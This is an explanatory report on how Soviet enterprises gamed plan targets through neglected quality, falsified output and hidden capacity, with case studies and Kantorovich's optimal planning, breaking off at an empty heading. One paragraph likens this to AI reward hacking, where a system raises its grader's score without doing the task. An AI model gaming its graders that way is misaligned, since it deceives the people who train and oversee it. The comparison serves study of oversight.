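# Soviet computer planning and target gaming: does richer measurement stop people and AI systems from gaming their targets?

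## How did Soviet plan targets work, and what does it mean to game them?

From the end of the 1920s until its collapse in 1991, the Soviet Union ran most of its economy by central plan. The state owned the factories, told each one what to produce and allotted the materials. Factory directors earned bonuses for fulfilling the plan, and many learned to meet their targets on paper without supplying the goods customers needed. From the late 1930s some Soviet mathematicians, and later computer enthusiasts, believed that better calculation and better information could fix this. Whether they could have succeeded depends on what was going wrong, and therefore on how targets reached the factories.

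### From the Politburo to the factory

The Politburo, the small committee at the head of the Communist Party, set the priorities. Gosplan, the state planning agency, turned them into a national production plan for broad groups of key goods. Industrial ministries divided Gosplan's totals among the enterprises in their branches, giving each its own plan to fulfil. According to Max Grunberg's account in P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning*, enterprises also sent reports and counter-proposals to their ministries, which added them up for Gosplan, and this was repeated several times before the plan became binding. In this report, "the centre" means everyone who set and checked plans from above: the party leadership, Gosplan, the ministries and the statistical office.

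Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, a ledger that compared the expected supply of a good with all the claims on it. If the steelworks would produce as many tonnes as the steel-using industries required, the plan was consistent for steel. But Gosplan could not handle every grade and size, so it planned in coarse categories. A plan could balance in tonnes while one factory received plate it could not use and another waited for thin sheet. Planners spent much of the year correcting such errors.

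What arrived at the enterprise was therefore usually a total. The economic historian Mark Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, reports that quotas in industry, construction and transport were mostly in roubles, at prices the planners had fixed, and that quotas for food and timber were in weight or volume. Other plans were in tonnes, in square metres or in number of pieces. The figure by which the centre judged an enterprise's plan fulfilment, whatever its unit, is known as a success indicator, and the judgement came down to one ratio:

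plan fulfilment = reported output ÷ planned output

The income and reputation of most managers and most officials depended on this ratio. The plan also had the force of law, so a director who lied about fulfilling it was committing a crime.

A Western firm that makes things nobody wants runs out of money. Soviet directors mostly did not have that problem, because the state covered an enterprise's losses and the director usually kept the job. Dissatisfied customers could not go elsewhere either, since goods were chronically short and an enterprise had little choice of supplier. Complaints about quality or wrong sizes counted for very little if the plan fulfilment figure was good.

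The bonus rules made that figure matter most at 100 percent of plan. Joseph Berliner, an American economist who interviewed Soviet emigrants in the 1950s, found that a director whose factory fell one percentage point short of its monthly output plan lost the whole bonus. Harrison gives Berliner's range for the loss as 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and up to 200 percent in individual cases. A director with a basic salary of 1,000 roubles a month would therefore receive another 200 to 500 roubles for reaching 100 percent of plan, but nothing for moving from 97 percent to 98 or even 99. The rest of the management team shared in the bonus, so they had the same reason to want that last point. Repeated failure could also bring reprimands or a transfer to a worse post.

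One result was a monthly cycle that Russians called *shturmovshchina*, "storming". Materials arrived late and work went slowly for the first weeks. As the deadline approached, the factory rushed to meet its target with overtime, substitute materials and improvised tools. It reached the total, but the goods made in the last days of the month were often poor.

### Three ways to improve the ratio

Gaming means raising the measured result without delivering what the measure was meant to represent. A director could game the fulfilment ratio in three ways, which require different remedies.

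**Neglecting what is not measured.** The enterprise reports its output accurately, but the director neglects whatever the indicator leaves out, such as quality, durability or the assortment (the mix of types and sizes that users need). The standard illustration is a nail factory. When its plan is set as a number of nails, it makes huge quantities of tiny ones. When the planners see the mistake and switch to weight, it makes a few enormous ones. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of what someone actually wants. Here, the number and weight of nails are both proxies for a supply of nails that builders can use.

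It is doubtful that this factory ever existed. Grunberg calls the story one of countless popular anecdotes. The part about weight matches a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*, usually dated to 1954, in which a factory has produced one gigantic nail that hangs from a crane. When a worker asks who needs such a thing, the manager replies that this is a trifle and that the factory has fulfilled its nail plan with this one nail. In 1957 the American magazine *Newsweek* reported the full version as fact and placed it in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In its account, the factory made small nails first, then large ones, but never medium ones, because neither quota gave it a reason to make them. *Newsweek* may have had a real factory in mind, or it may have repeated a joke without knowing it was one.

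The behaviour is much better documented than the nail story. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the country from the mid-1950s to 1964, complained publicly about chandeliers and sofas. The chandeliers were too heavy because their makers had plans in tonnes, and the sofas were too big because making them that way was the easiest way for furniture factories to fulfil plans in roubles. Steelworks rolled their sheet too thick and avoided orders for thin sheet, which took time and added little weight. Road hauliers had plans in tonne-kilometres (one tonne carried one kilometre), so lorries made pointless journeys. A chemical-equipment factory in Tambov put off switching to better models because they were lighter. Delaying better designs is perhaps the most damaging of these practices, since a new design that disrupts production for a month threatens that month's bonus even if it weighs the same as the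 old one.

Gaming these targets took little cunning. The ministry set a target for total output, but customers needed a particular mix of products, and the mix that made the total easiest to reach was very unlikely to be the one they needed.

Some enterprises added fictitious output to their reports of plan fulfilment. Soviet officials called these additions *pripiski*, from a verb meaning "to add on". The indicator itself may still be a good proxy for what the country needs. For example, the plan might ask for 1,000 tractors of a given model when the country needs exactly that many, but the enterprise builds 960 and reports 1,000.

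Managers seem to have invented output less often than they misdated it. Berliner's informants told him that inventing a figure was a serious crime that few would risk. But managers did frequently "prolong the day", or the month, by counting output from the first days of the next period towards the one that had just ended. The goods existed, or soon would, but were reported in the wrong period. A sharp threshold at 100 percent would encourage this practice, and it would be hard to stop because a factory that has borrowed three days from February begins February three days behind. The archives give a less reassuring picture than the interviews of how common larger frauds were.

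**Hiding capacity.** A director can also improve the ratio of actual to planned output by keeping the plan low. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, the economist Martin Weitzman explains that under an ordinary system of rewards for fulfilling the plan, managers try to convince their superiors that little can be produced, so that they receive an easier target. Enterprises told the centre that their machines could do less than they could. They also asked for more materials than they needed, which made the plan easier to meet.

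Managers who understate what their factories can make also have to hold back output, or the production record will contradict them. This is part of the ratchet effect, in which managers hold back because good results now bring harder targets later. The economists Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole explain that a firm knows its own possibilities better than the planner does. The planner revises the firm's terms after watching its performance, and the firm, expecting this, underproduces. Suppose a factory could make 120 machines a year and has a plan for 100. If it makes 120, its director collects the bonus but may well face a plan for 118 next year, with no margin for a broken furnace or a late delivery. If it makes 102, the director still collects the bonus, and next year's plan will probably be around 103. The unseen loss to the country is 18 machines a year.

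Hidden capacity is harder to detect than the other two kinds of gaming. A customer can see that a nail is bad, and an inspector can discover that tractors are missing, but the accounts don't show the 18 machines, even though every entry may be true.

Unreliable supplies also drove some of the hoarding, so self-interest does not explain all of it. Enterprises kept large stocks of materials and made critical components themselves because they could not count on deliveries, and a director with a secret reserve could still deliver in a month when the supplier failed. Harrison observes that directors often had to break rules to get the job done at all, and that their superiors commonly could not tell whether a given violation was loyal or self-serving.

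### What the centre lacked

Soviet planning suffered from three different shortages, but people who thought better technology could fix it tended to describe them all as a shortage of information.

One was a lack of data. Central planners often had no figures, or only coarse ones, on available resources and users' needs. They planned sheet steel by the tonne partly because nobody had told them which thicknesses each factory needed.

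Planners were also short of computing power. Even with a complete list of requirements, clerks with paper forms could not have worked out in time a plan that met them all. Grunberg describes central planners who could not keep up with the figures they already had, and so fell back on broad categories. Both shortages contributed to the same kind of gaming. A director can exploit a total only because the centre asks for a total, so it was reasonable to hope that a centre able to collect and process detailed requirements might ask for the right nails by size and leave much less room for neglect.

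The system also lacked people willing to tell the truth and act on the plan. The director of the tractor factory knows that only 960 of the 1,000 reported tractors exist, and so does the buyer who received too few. Harrison points out that false deliveries were usually obvious at once to the enterprise waiting for the goods, so the supplier needed the buyer to keep quiet. The officials directly above the factory might not want to hear about it, since their standing depended on plan fulfilment by those below them. In such a case the information exists, but nobody has a reason to send it to the ministry. If the same director reported daily over a faster line, the reports would still list 1,000 tractors. Even if the centre had drawn up an excellent plan from honest figures, it would still have needed enterprises to carry it out, and many were in the habit of haggling among themselves over the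 materials they had been sent.

These shortages sometimes overlap. When a ministry refuses to hand over its statistics, the planner is short of data, but a bigger computer can't fix the ministry's unwillingness to share it. Soviet planners often faced this problem.

### Cybernetics and the hope of a truthful machine

The most promising science was cybernetics, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed in 1948 as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the heating up or down. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* summarises cybernetics as the view that such mechanisms were fundamentally the same in biology, technology and society. If so, an economy was also a control system, and a badly run one had poor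 feedback that engineers might know how to repair. Under Stalin the Soviet press had mocked these ideas; in 1950 the science editor of the *Literary Gazette* ridiculed using computers to process economic information. After Stalin's death in 1953 the attitude reversed. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* recounts how scientists who wanted to be rid of Stalinist dogma took up the computer as a symbol of objectivity and truth. Under Khrushchev cybernetics won official favour. The appeal is understandable because a computer had no reason to distort the figures, but the people who typed them in still had bonuses to protect.

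This way of thinking led to the remedy of richer measurement, which means measuring more things, or measuring the same things more accurately, more often or in finer detail. A stronger version, independent measurement, uses data that the party being judged neither supplies nor can easily alter, such as a reading from a sealed meter instead of a director's report. Does richer measurement stop all three kinds of gaming (neglecting what goes unmeasured, reporting falsely and hiding capacity), or only some of them?

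People who train and regulate AI systems now have a practical reason to ask the same question. Developers train a system to score well with a grader, which may be a test, a rubric, a person or another model. The score is only a proxy for the task, so the system can learn to raise it without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some proposals to prevent it rely on more complete graders and closer monitoring, much as the Soviet reformers relied on more complete statistics.

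## Did more indicators and more inspectors stop the gaming?

The central authorities also tried to stop gaming without using computers. Investigators checked managers' reports in Stalin's time, and a series of reforms starting in 1965 changed the success indicators.

### From gross output to net output

Until 1965 the main success indicator in industry was gross output, the value in roubles of everything an enterprise produced, including unfinished goods. *Soviet Planning*, by Kushnirsky, an economist who worked for almost 14 years at a Gosplan research institute in Ukraine before emigrating, describes two ways managers exploited the unfinished goods. A factory could complete few products and still meet its plan by accumulating half-made ones. Managers also valued these stocks low when planning the year and high when reporting on it, and the difference counted as output.

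In 1965, premier Alexei Kosygin introduced a reform that replaced gross output targets with targets for sales revenue and profit. Only goods that a customer had accepted now counted, so a factory got no credit for a half-built machine. The government also set targets for fewer individual products, with 615 on its list for 1968, half as many as in 1964. The reformers hoped that factories with more freedom and a need to sell would pay attention to what customers wanted.

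But customers still had no other supplier. A buyer that rejected a bad delivery risked getting a worse one next time, or none, and then missing its own plan. Kushnirsky reports that buyers agreed to whatever terms suited the supplier. Thousands of broken contracts went to state arbitration each year, and the buyer was always the injured party.

The sales revenue target also rewarded enterprises for using expensive inputs. Suppose a factory buys parts for 800 roubles, adds 200 roubles' worth of its own work and sells a pump for 1,000. If it uses parts costing 1,300 instead, it can sell the pump for 1,500, so the same work counts for 50% more towards its plan. Machine-building plants could do this especially easily, and an enterprise could exceed its plan in roubles while making fewer items than planned. Power and gas suppliers tried to sell as much energy as possible, particularly at the end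 of the year if they risked missing their sales plan. The centre dropped the indicator in those industries in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis.

Profit depended on prices, which officials set. The Soviet economist Fedorenko (1967), in *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, complained that these prices stayed the same for years while production conditions changed, so the most profitable mix of products was not necessarily the most useful. Fedorenko also criticized the bonus rules because an enterprise's incentive fund was a percentage of its wage fund, so a director who let surplus workers go might shrink the bonuses of everyone who stayed.

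The centre responded with more indicators. It restored targets for labour productivity in 1973 and added one for the share of high-quality goods in 1976. The number of products it allocated centrally had fallen from about 4,000 before the reform to about 2,700 at the end of the 1960s, but by 1981 it was back to about 4,000.

One of these additions was a good example of richer measurement. A factory with a sales plan of 100 million roubles could fall 10 million short on a difficult order, sell 12 million extra of something easy, and report 102 million. Under a method that planners developed in 1976–77, they counted each delivery separately, and a surplus on one order no longer made up for a shortfall on another:

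counted sales = planned sales − value of undelivered orders

The same factory now scored 90 million, and its director could not improve the score by making more of the easy product. In 1979 planners used this rule to cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles. Yet Kushnirsky says the rule had little effect on deliveries, partly because plans and orders changed so often that planners struggled to tell which enterprises had broken a contract. Since 1967 ministries had also been able to change an enterprise's output targets mid-year with Gosplan's agreement, so they could rescue a failing factory without anyone falsifying a figure.

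A 1979 decree demoted sales revenue in favour of normative net output. Officials set a standard allowance for wages and profit for each product, and credited the enterprise with only that amount. The pump would now count as 200 roubles whatever its parts cost, so using expensive materials gained nothing. But managers now had a reason to favour products whose allowance was generous for the work involved. Bonuses also depended on the number of employees, product quality, deliveries and profit, so managers could look for the combination of results that was easiest to achieve.

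Kushnirsky describes a regular cycle. The centre presented a new indicator as a remedy, specialists began writing memoranda about its faults, and after a few years another took its place. Most planners he had worked with were well qualified, but he thought the search for a perfect criterion was a mistake because the weakness lay in the economy's foundations rather than in planning methods. The planners' changes did stop particular tricks, but planners still had to add unlike goods together in roubles and rely on figures that the enterprises supplied.

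### What the investigators found

The Soviet Union had many people checking those figures, including statisticians, party controllers and police. Former officials told Western interviewers that fear of discovery kept pripiski small. "Everyone is checking up all the time," one of them said. Harrison compared their accounts with secret records from the 1940s to the early 1960s.

In July 1946 the government issued a secret decree against pripiski, and 160 trials had taken place by June 1947. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people charged in the first four months. Most went to prison, and four were sentenced to death. Harrison studied the 59 trials that the Soviet republics' justice ministries had summarised for Moscow. He also used the files of the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Most managers were members. The files for 1943 to 1962 contained 101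 complaints of plan fraud, and investigators considered 88 of them proven.

These frauds were large, averaging 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party investigations, although only 10 trials and 29 investigations have a usable figure. The average loss was about 125,000 roubles per trial and nearly 1.7 million per party investigation, at a time when a typical state employee earned between 570 and 1,000 roubles a month. Frauds in the party investigations lasted seven to eight months on average.

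The offenders seldom acted alone. The average trial had about three defendants and the average party investigation about five offenders. In the largest investigation, 76 officials knew what was going on.

Managers who faked output also avoided claiming much more than the plan required. In the 16 party cases for which Harrison found the claimed result, the median was 100.9 percent of plan. The ratchet effect seems to have limited even fictitious output.

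Harrison sorts the schemes into four types by how the manager covered the shortfall. The rarest, with five party cases, was self-insurance, in which the manager drew on hidden reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir fulfilled its plan with undeclared machines, and a building-materials factory near Moscow used undeclared workers. Both produced real goods but reported false productivity. In 1958 a cotton farm in Uzbekistan achieved impressive yields by sowing land it had not declared. In all five cases the manager was also involved in other abuses, and the fraud was discovered only because an insider complained about those other abuses.

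Co-insurance, with 21 cases, meant borrowing output from the next period with the buyer's consent. Tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had fulfilled its August 1943 plan on the last day of the month, but it finished on 15 September. At the end of September it still had 44 percent of that month's plan to produce. The provincial party secretary knew and told the director to catch up by 5 October. The factory reported 100.3 percent on 2 October but did not reach that figure until the 15th. Then the tank minister congratulated it on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the secret got out.

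Harrison classes 15 cases as simple fraud, meaning that the manager did not intend to make up the shortfall and had no partner to share the risk. A transport depot, for example, invented journeys for its drivers. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Cheliabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roof. The residents protested, and the scandal became public.

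The most elaborate schemes were joint ventures, in which buyer and seller planned the deception together. Harrison counts 23, nearly all in the countryside. In November 1960 officials in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, gave local farms receipts for 2,000 tonnes of potatoes, supposedly in storage until spring. The state procurement office paid the farms 680,000 roubles. In spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at the retail price, for 1.4 million roubles. The farms' records showed a fulfilled delivery plan, and the procurement office could show 2,000 tonnes bought and sold at the proper margin. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without potatoes.

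An auditor would naturally compare what the seller reported delivering with what the buyer reported receiving. In Ovruch the two would have matched. The discrepancy showed up in the farms' shrinking bank balances and in another region's food shops, where an auditor of the potato plan had no particular reason to look.

### Why superiors protected offenders

In Harrison's cases, people close to the fraud usually exposed it. These whistle-blowers took a risk, because they tended to complain about colleagues and immediate superiors, who could retaliate long before Moscow replied. The authorities knew that retaliation was normal.

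Even proven complaints often led to light punishment. In four out of five party cases, the worst penalty was a transfer to another post. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven, and Harrison found no relation between the size of a fraud and the severity of the punishment. Senior people were the least likely to be tried. Local party leaders, local government officials and ministry staff made up about a fifth of the offenders in the party investigations, but only about one in twenty of the defendants in the trials.

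Part of the explanation is that superiors' careers depended on their subordinates fulfilling the plan. The regime was also short of experienced managers and reluctant to remove them.

If a target was impossible, punishing a director for missing it might force someone important to admit that the target was a mistake. Harrison suggests that letting the director lie about it was sometimes easier for everyone, and this seems right. A superior could therefore know everything about a fraud and still prefer the false report.

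The party control commission was independent of the factory, since it was not a local body and its members had no potato plan to fulfil. But it was not independent of politics. It served leaders who did not want to lose useful people, and it looked for reasons to close cases.

### How much did they miss?

Harrison could study only the frauds that were detected and then passed on by officials. In the late 1950s the control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year, on all kinds of grievances, and took up about 1,000. Justice ministries probably chose their more striking trials to summarise for Moscow. The averages of 25 and 22 percent therefore describe the frauds that reached central officials, and the typical false report may well have been much smaller, as the emigrants said. Their claim that large frauds were too dangerous to be common is less convincing, because dozens of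 large frauds appear in a small set of files from a country with tens of thousands of enterprises.

Harrison also tries to infer which kinds of fraud investigators missed. The trials include surprisingly few groups of three to five people, and the party cases show the same gap, though less clearly. He suggests that groups of this size were the best at hiding because they were big enough to include the buyer and a friendly superior but small enough to keep a secret. The idea is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about how group sizes were distributed among all frauds, detected or not, which nobody can check.

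For decades, Western economists who used Soviet statistics relied on the economist Alec Nove's 1956 assumption, known as the law of "equal cheating". Nove accepted that managers exaggerated, but saw no reason to think they exaggerated more in one year than in another. If reported output is 5 percent too high every year, the growth rate is still correct.

Harrison's party cases do not fit this well. They peak during the war, again in 1952, and most sharply in 1960. The average fraud became larger at these peaks, which suggests that inspectors weren't just working harder, since they would then have caught more petty offenders and the average would have fallen. Harrison concludes that pripiski probably distorted long-run growth figures little but may have distorted particular years by unknown amounts. The peaks are hard to measure because there were fewer than five party cases a year on average.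 Still, if the amount of lying varies, a statistician can't correct the reports by subtracting a fixed percentage.

### The Riazan meat affair

The peak of 1960 included the best-known Soviet case of collusion. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per head by 1965, which required annual deliveries to rise from 8 million tonnes to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader of Riazan province near Moscow, made spectacular promises, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed them. Other provinces followed.

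At first the reported deliveries soared. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and the same meat was moved between provinces so that the state would buy it more than once. A smaller scheme in Kalinin province, north-west of Moscow, shows how this kind of resale worked. In December 1958 officials of one district told a dozen farm managers to pool their cash and buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then delivered the products to the state as their own output. They lost money on every kilogram because the shops charged more than the state paid.

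This can work for one province, which can buy from its neighbours, but not for all of them at once. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. The promised meat did not appear in the shops, and in January 1961 the affair became a public scandal. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders fell into disgrace, and in May the government set a penalty of up to three years in prison for false accounting.

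There had been evidence for some time, since bankers could see the farms' debts and shoppers could see that there was no meat. The control commission admitted in 1961 that it had received warnings about false reporting in agriculture but had neither put them together nor told the party's Central Committee. Nobody hurried to do so, probably because Khrushchev himself had backed the promises. Harrison adds that meeting the target honestly would have meant slaughtering even more animals, which would have left less meat in later years.

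### Uzbek cotton and the satellite photographs

Independent measurement should work better, because it doesn't rely on the people who have to fulfil the plan. A case from Uzbekistan, the republic that supplied most of the Soviet Union's cotton, seems to prove this.

In the late 1970s the central government wanted six million tonnes of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan. *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (Cucciolla, 2017) argues that the political legitimacy of the republic's leaders came to depend on reaching that figure, whatever the consequences. *Legitimation through Self-Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that fraud under Sharaf Rashidov, who led the Uzbek party from 1959 until his death in 1983, cost the state almost four billion roubles between 1976 and 1983.

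In September 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ‘Cotton Mafia’ in Spotlight* gave a dramatic account of how Moscow found out. Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, became party leader in November 1982 after Leonid Brezhnev died. He wondered why reported cotton harvests kept rising while cotton cloth output did not. He then examined satellite photographs and saw that much of the land supposedly planted with cotton was desert.

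The Uzbek scientist Sadykov (1981) states in *On the Further Development of Fundamental and Applied Research in Cotton Growing* that a tonne of raw cotton yields 340 kilograms of fibre, enough for 3,500 metres of cloth. A million falsely reported tonnes would leave the country short of up to 3.5 billion metres, depending on how much cotton went to exports and other uses.

Sadykov's ratio may also explain why estimates of the fraud differ so much. The Los Angeles Times puts it at more than a million tonnes a year, and Cucciolla at 270,000 to 340,000. If the newspaper meant raw cotton and Cucciolla meant fibre, the two roughly agree, since a million tonnes of raw cotton would give 340,000 tonnes of fibre.

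The photographs are much less certain. The newspaper attributes the story that Andropov summoned Rashidov and demanded an explanation to unnamed "Soviet sources", but it gives no source for the satellite images. Cucciolla's account of how the affair began does not include them. In his account, prosecutors from Moscow and KGB officers made the first inquiries. His thesis traces the exposure to the "Bukhara affair" of 1983, a corruption case in one Uzbek city.

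*Up Against the "Mafia"* (Loshak, 1988), a Soviet magazine-style profile of the chief investigator, Telman Gdlian, also suggests that the investigation began with local people who knew what was happening. It describes a case that grew out of bribe-taking by police and trade officials in Bukhara. When Rashidov learned who had exposed them, he got the heads of the republic's KGB removed. Andropov may also have seen satellite photographs, but there is only weak evidence that they started the investigation or even contributed much to it.

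Photographs would also have been limited, since they could show that a field was empty but not how much cotton a planted field had produced. A photograph of the farm that sowed undeclared land in 1958 would have shown more planted land than the farm had declared.

More importantly, Moscow already had the means to detect the fraud before 1983. It had had reconnaissance satellites since the early 1960s, and its statisticians published the figures for cloth. Spinning mills must have noticed that fibre was missing. Pasilov's *“Cotton case” in Uzbekistan*, which draws on Uzbek archives and interviews, adds that the heads of some ministries in Moscow took part in the corruption. Prosecutors said that Yuri Churbanov, the deputy interior minister and Brezhnev's son-in-law, had taken bribes to protect the Uzbek leaders from investigation. After Brezhnev died, it became safer for officials to acknowledge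 the fraud.

The false reports continued after investigators arrived. The target of six million tonnes was still in place, and false reporting was still the easiest way to meet it. Rashidov's successor, Inamzhon Usmankhodzhaev, pledged at Rashidov's grave to meet the target. Gdlian's team was already in the republic when, Loshak reports, Usmankhodzhaev ordered another 240,000 tonnes of raw cotton added to the total. Loshak puts the additions for that year at nearly a million tonnes.

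Cucciolla's *The Last Purge* (2026) treats the affair as the last large-scale anti-corruption purge of the late Soviet era. By January 1985, 10 of the republic's 13 provincial party leaders had lost their posts, along with 260 city and district secretaries. Moscow later sent hundreds of officials, most of them Russian, to take over senior positions. The criminal cases officially involved more than 20,000 people.

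Many Uzbeks came to see this as collective punishment. In 1989 a Soviet deputy prosecutor general accused Gdlian and his colleague Nikolai Ivanov of extorting confessions, including by torture, and an Uzbek commission helped rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners. Islam Karimov, who became party leader that year and later president of independent Uzbekistan, made the affair a symbol of Soviet oppression. His government rehabilitated Rashidov too, as The Moscow Times reported in *Rashidov Rehabilitated*. Forced confessions are a good reason to doubt particular convictions, but Pasilov's interviews confirm that senior and middle-ranking officials deliberately falsified harvest figures for money and medals.

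### Did the centre lack information or the will to use it?

The centre did lack information about hidden capacity. Investigators caught only five managers living off secret reserves, all by accident. Where a factory neglected quality or assortment, the centre didn't know its customers' detailed needs, and the contract-by-contract delivery rule was a sensible attempt to record them. More data could have helped there, but customers also needed the power to refuse bad goods.

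Pripiski were different because many people usually knew about them. Better records might have let Moscow find more of them, and the lie about Uzbek cotton would have been harder to sustain if someone outside the cotton business had published a serious annual estimate of the harvest. But in Cheliabinsk, Riazan and Uzbekistan, the officials best placed to act on the truth had helped create the false report or stood to gain from it. A Soviet statistical official told an interviewer in 1989 that pripiski were "a system" that had survived decades of monitoring, and that enforcement weakened as the target became more important.

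The practice has also outlived the Soviet Union. Kun.uz's *Cotton harvest is mixed with sand bags in Andijan* (October 2018) reported that a cotton collection point in eastern Uzbekistan had been receiving bags of sand among its deliveries for more than a week. The sand added the weight the district needed to meet its target. Workers noticed and told their managers, who replied, "Do your work quietly, do not interfere."

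## What did Kantorovich's optimal planning solve, and what did it take for granted?

New indicators and more inspectors could at best make a factory carry out its plan. Central planners still had no way of knowing whether the plan was good, since a plan can match supplies to needs exactly and still assign work to the wrong machines. Leonid Kantorovich, a Leningrad mathematician, found a way to calculate the best plan, and his followers hoped to run the whole Soviet economy with his method.

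### The plywood problem

In 1937, the laboratory of the Plywood Trust asked Kantorovich how to divide work among eight machines that peeled wood into thin sheets. There were five kinds of wood, and each machine worked at a different speed on each kind. The first, for example, could peel 4 units of one wood or 16.5 units of another in the same time. The engineers wanted to peel as much as possible, with the five woods in fixed proportions and every machine running all the time. *L. V. Kantorovich* (Gardner, 1990) gives the original figures. *L. V. Kantorovich and linear programming* (2007), by Kantorovich's pupil Vershik, dates the question to 1938.

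The obvious plan is to have each machine peel all five woods in the right proportions. That yields about 75.1 units in total on the figures Gardner prints. The best plan yields 78.7, nearly 5 percent more from the same machines in the same hours. The best plan is hard to find by trial because eight machines can be divided among five woods in so many ways. Ordinary calculus doesn't help either, because it is a way to find the top of a smooth curve and this problem has only flat faces and corners.

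In a 1939 booklet, Kantorovich solved the problem by giving each kind of wood a provisional price and adjusting the prices until they led to the right plan. He called these prices resolving multipliers, and economists now call them shadow prices. A shadow price is the value that an optimal plan implies for one more unit of a product or resource. The wider subject became known as linear programming, the study of how to maximize or minimize a quantity when it and all the limits on it follow straight-line relationships.

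### Two machines and two woods

Gardner explains the method with a smaller case. In one shift, machine 1 can peel 10 units of either wood. Machine 2 can peel 20 units of wood 1 or 40 units of wood 2. The plant needs equal amounts of both. If machine 1 spends a share *a* of its shift on wood 1, and machine 2 spends a share *b*, then

wood 1 = 10*a* + 20*b*

wood 2 = 10(1 − *a*) + 40(1 − *b*)

and the task is to make the smaller of these two amounts as large as possible.

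Machine 2 is faster at both woods, so the plant should divide the work by comparing how much wood 2 each machine could have peeled in the time it spends on wood 1. In the time machine 1 takes to peel one unit of wood 1, it could peel one unit of wood 2, while machine 2 could peel two. Machine 1 should therefore peel only wood 1, which makes 10 units. Machine 2 should spend half its shift on each wood, adding 10 units of wood 1 and 20 of wood 2. The plant ends up with 20 units of each, and no other division of the work gives more.

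A director judged on the total number of units would put both machines on wood 2. The plant would then make 50 units, against 40 under the best plan, but none of them would be wood 1. This is the nail factory's mistake, and Kantorovich's way of stating the problem rules it out because unmatched wood doesn't count.

The shadow prices follow from the same comparison. Once machine 1 is peeling only wood 1, any further unit of wood 1 has to come from machine 2, which means giving up two units of wood 2. So wood 1 is worth twice as much as wood 2. If wood 2 has a price of 1 rouble and wood 1 a price of 2, the manager of machine 1 can earn 20 roubles from wood 1 or 10 from wood 2, and chooses wood 1 without knowing anything about the other machine. The manager of machine 2 can earn 40 roubles either way, so is willing to peel whatever mix the order requires. At equal prices, machine 2 would peel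 only wood 2, and the plant could never make more than 10 matched pairs.

Kantorovich found such prices by correcting a first guess. The plant could make at most 30 units of wood 1 or 50 of wood 2, so a reasonable guess is 5 roubles for wood 1 and 3 for wood 2. Machine 1 then earns most from wood 1 and machine 2 from wood 2, which gives 10 units of wood 1 and 40 of wood 2. Wood 1 is too scarce, so its price goes up until machine 2 earns as much from peeling it as from peeling wood 2. This happens at 6 roubles, and 6 to 3 is the correct ratio. The plywood engineers' full problem takes seven such rounds. Gardner points out that this procedure was not yet guaranteed to work, because with many products it is unclear which prices to change, and the corrections might repeat without end. The American mathematician George Dantzig later supplied the simplex algorithm, which always finishes.

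Kantorovich proved that the prices always exist for problems of this kind. On a graph of the two outputs, the possible plans form a solid shape with straight edges, and the plans that would be better than the best one lie outside it. A straight line can separate the two regions, and its slope is the price ratio. Gardner explains that, in economic terms, an optimal plan comes with prices even if nobody mentioned money when setting the problem, and that no prices would support a wasteful plan.

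But the prices can't replace the order for equal amounts. At 2 roubles for wood 1 and 1 rouble for wood 2, the plant's output is worth 60 roubles whether it makes 20 of each or 30 of wood 1 and none of wood 2. A director judged only on the value of output, even at perfect prices, would have no reason to prefer the mix customers need.

Machine time has a shadow price too. Measured in matched pairs of woods, a full shift is worth 6.67 pairs on machine 1 and 13.33 on machine 2, which together account for all 20 pairs. A planner with money for more machine time can see from these prices where to spend it.

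### The same calculation with a false report

So far the planner has known what each machine can do. The following variation is this report's, not Gardner's. Suppose the manager of machine 2 wants an easy target and tells the planner that the machine can peel only 15 units of wood 1 or 30 of wood 2, three quarters of the true figures. The planner solves the problem correctly with these numbers.

| | True figures | False report |
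|---|---|---|
| Machine 2's stated capacity (wood 1 or wood 2) | 20 or 40 | 15 or 30 |
| Best plan the planner can find | 20 of each | 16.67 of each |
| Price of wood 1 relative to wood 2 | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Share of the shift machine 2 really needs | 100 percent | 75 percent |

The plant loses a sixth of its output, and machine 2's manager gains a quarter of a shift in reserve. The lie can't be detected from the solution, because the plan still balances, the manager of machine 1 still prefers wood 1, and the price ratio is unchanged, since the false report scaled both of machine 2's figures down equally. A faster computer would calculate the 16.67 to more decimal places but would not expose the lie.

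The error also affects later decisions. A shift on machine 2 now appears to be worth 10 matched pairs instead of 13.33, so a planner deciding whether to buy another machine of this type would undervalue it by a quarter. Other lies also distort the product prices. If the manager had reported 10 or 40 units, understating only wood 1, the best plan would have been 16 of each and the price ratio 4 to 1. Anyone using those prices would have been misled about how scarce wood 1 was.

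Richer measurement, such as a meter recording when machine 2 is running, would expose an idle quarter of a shift, but the manager could then run the machine all day at three quarters of its speed. The meter would show full use, and the output records would confirm that the machine peels 15 or 30 units in a shift. To learn the machine's true capacity, the planner would need someone to test it at its proper speed or a way to give the manager a reason to use it fully, and Kantorovich's mathematics doesn't provide either.

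### Scrap metal and taxi fares

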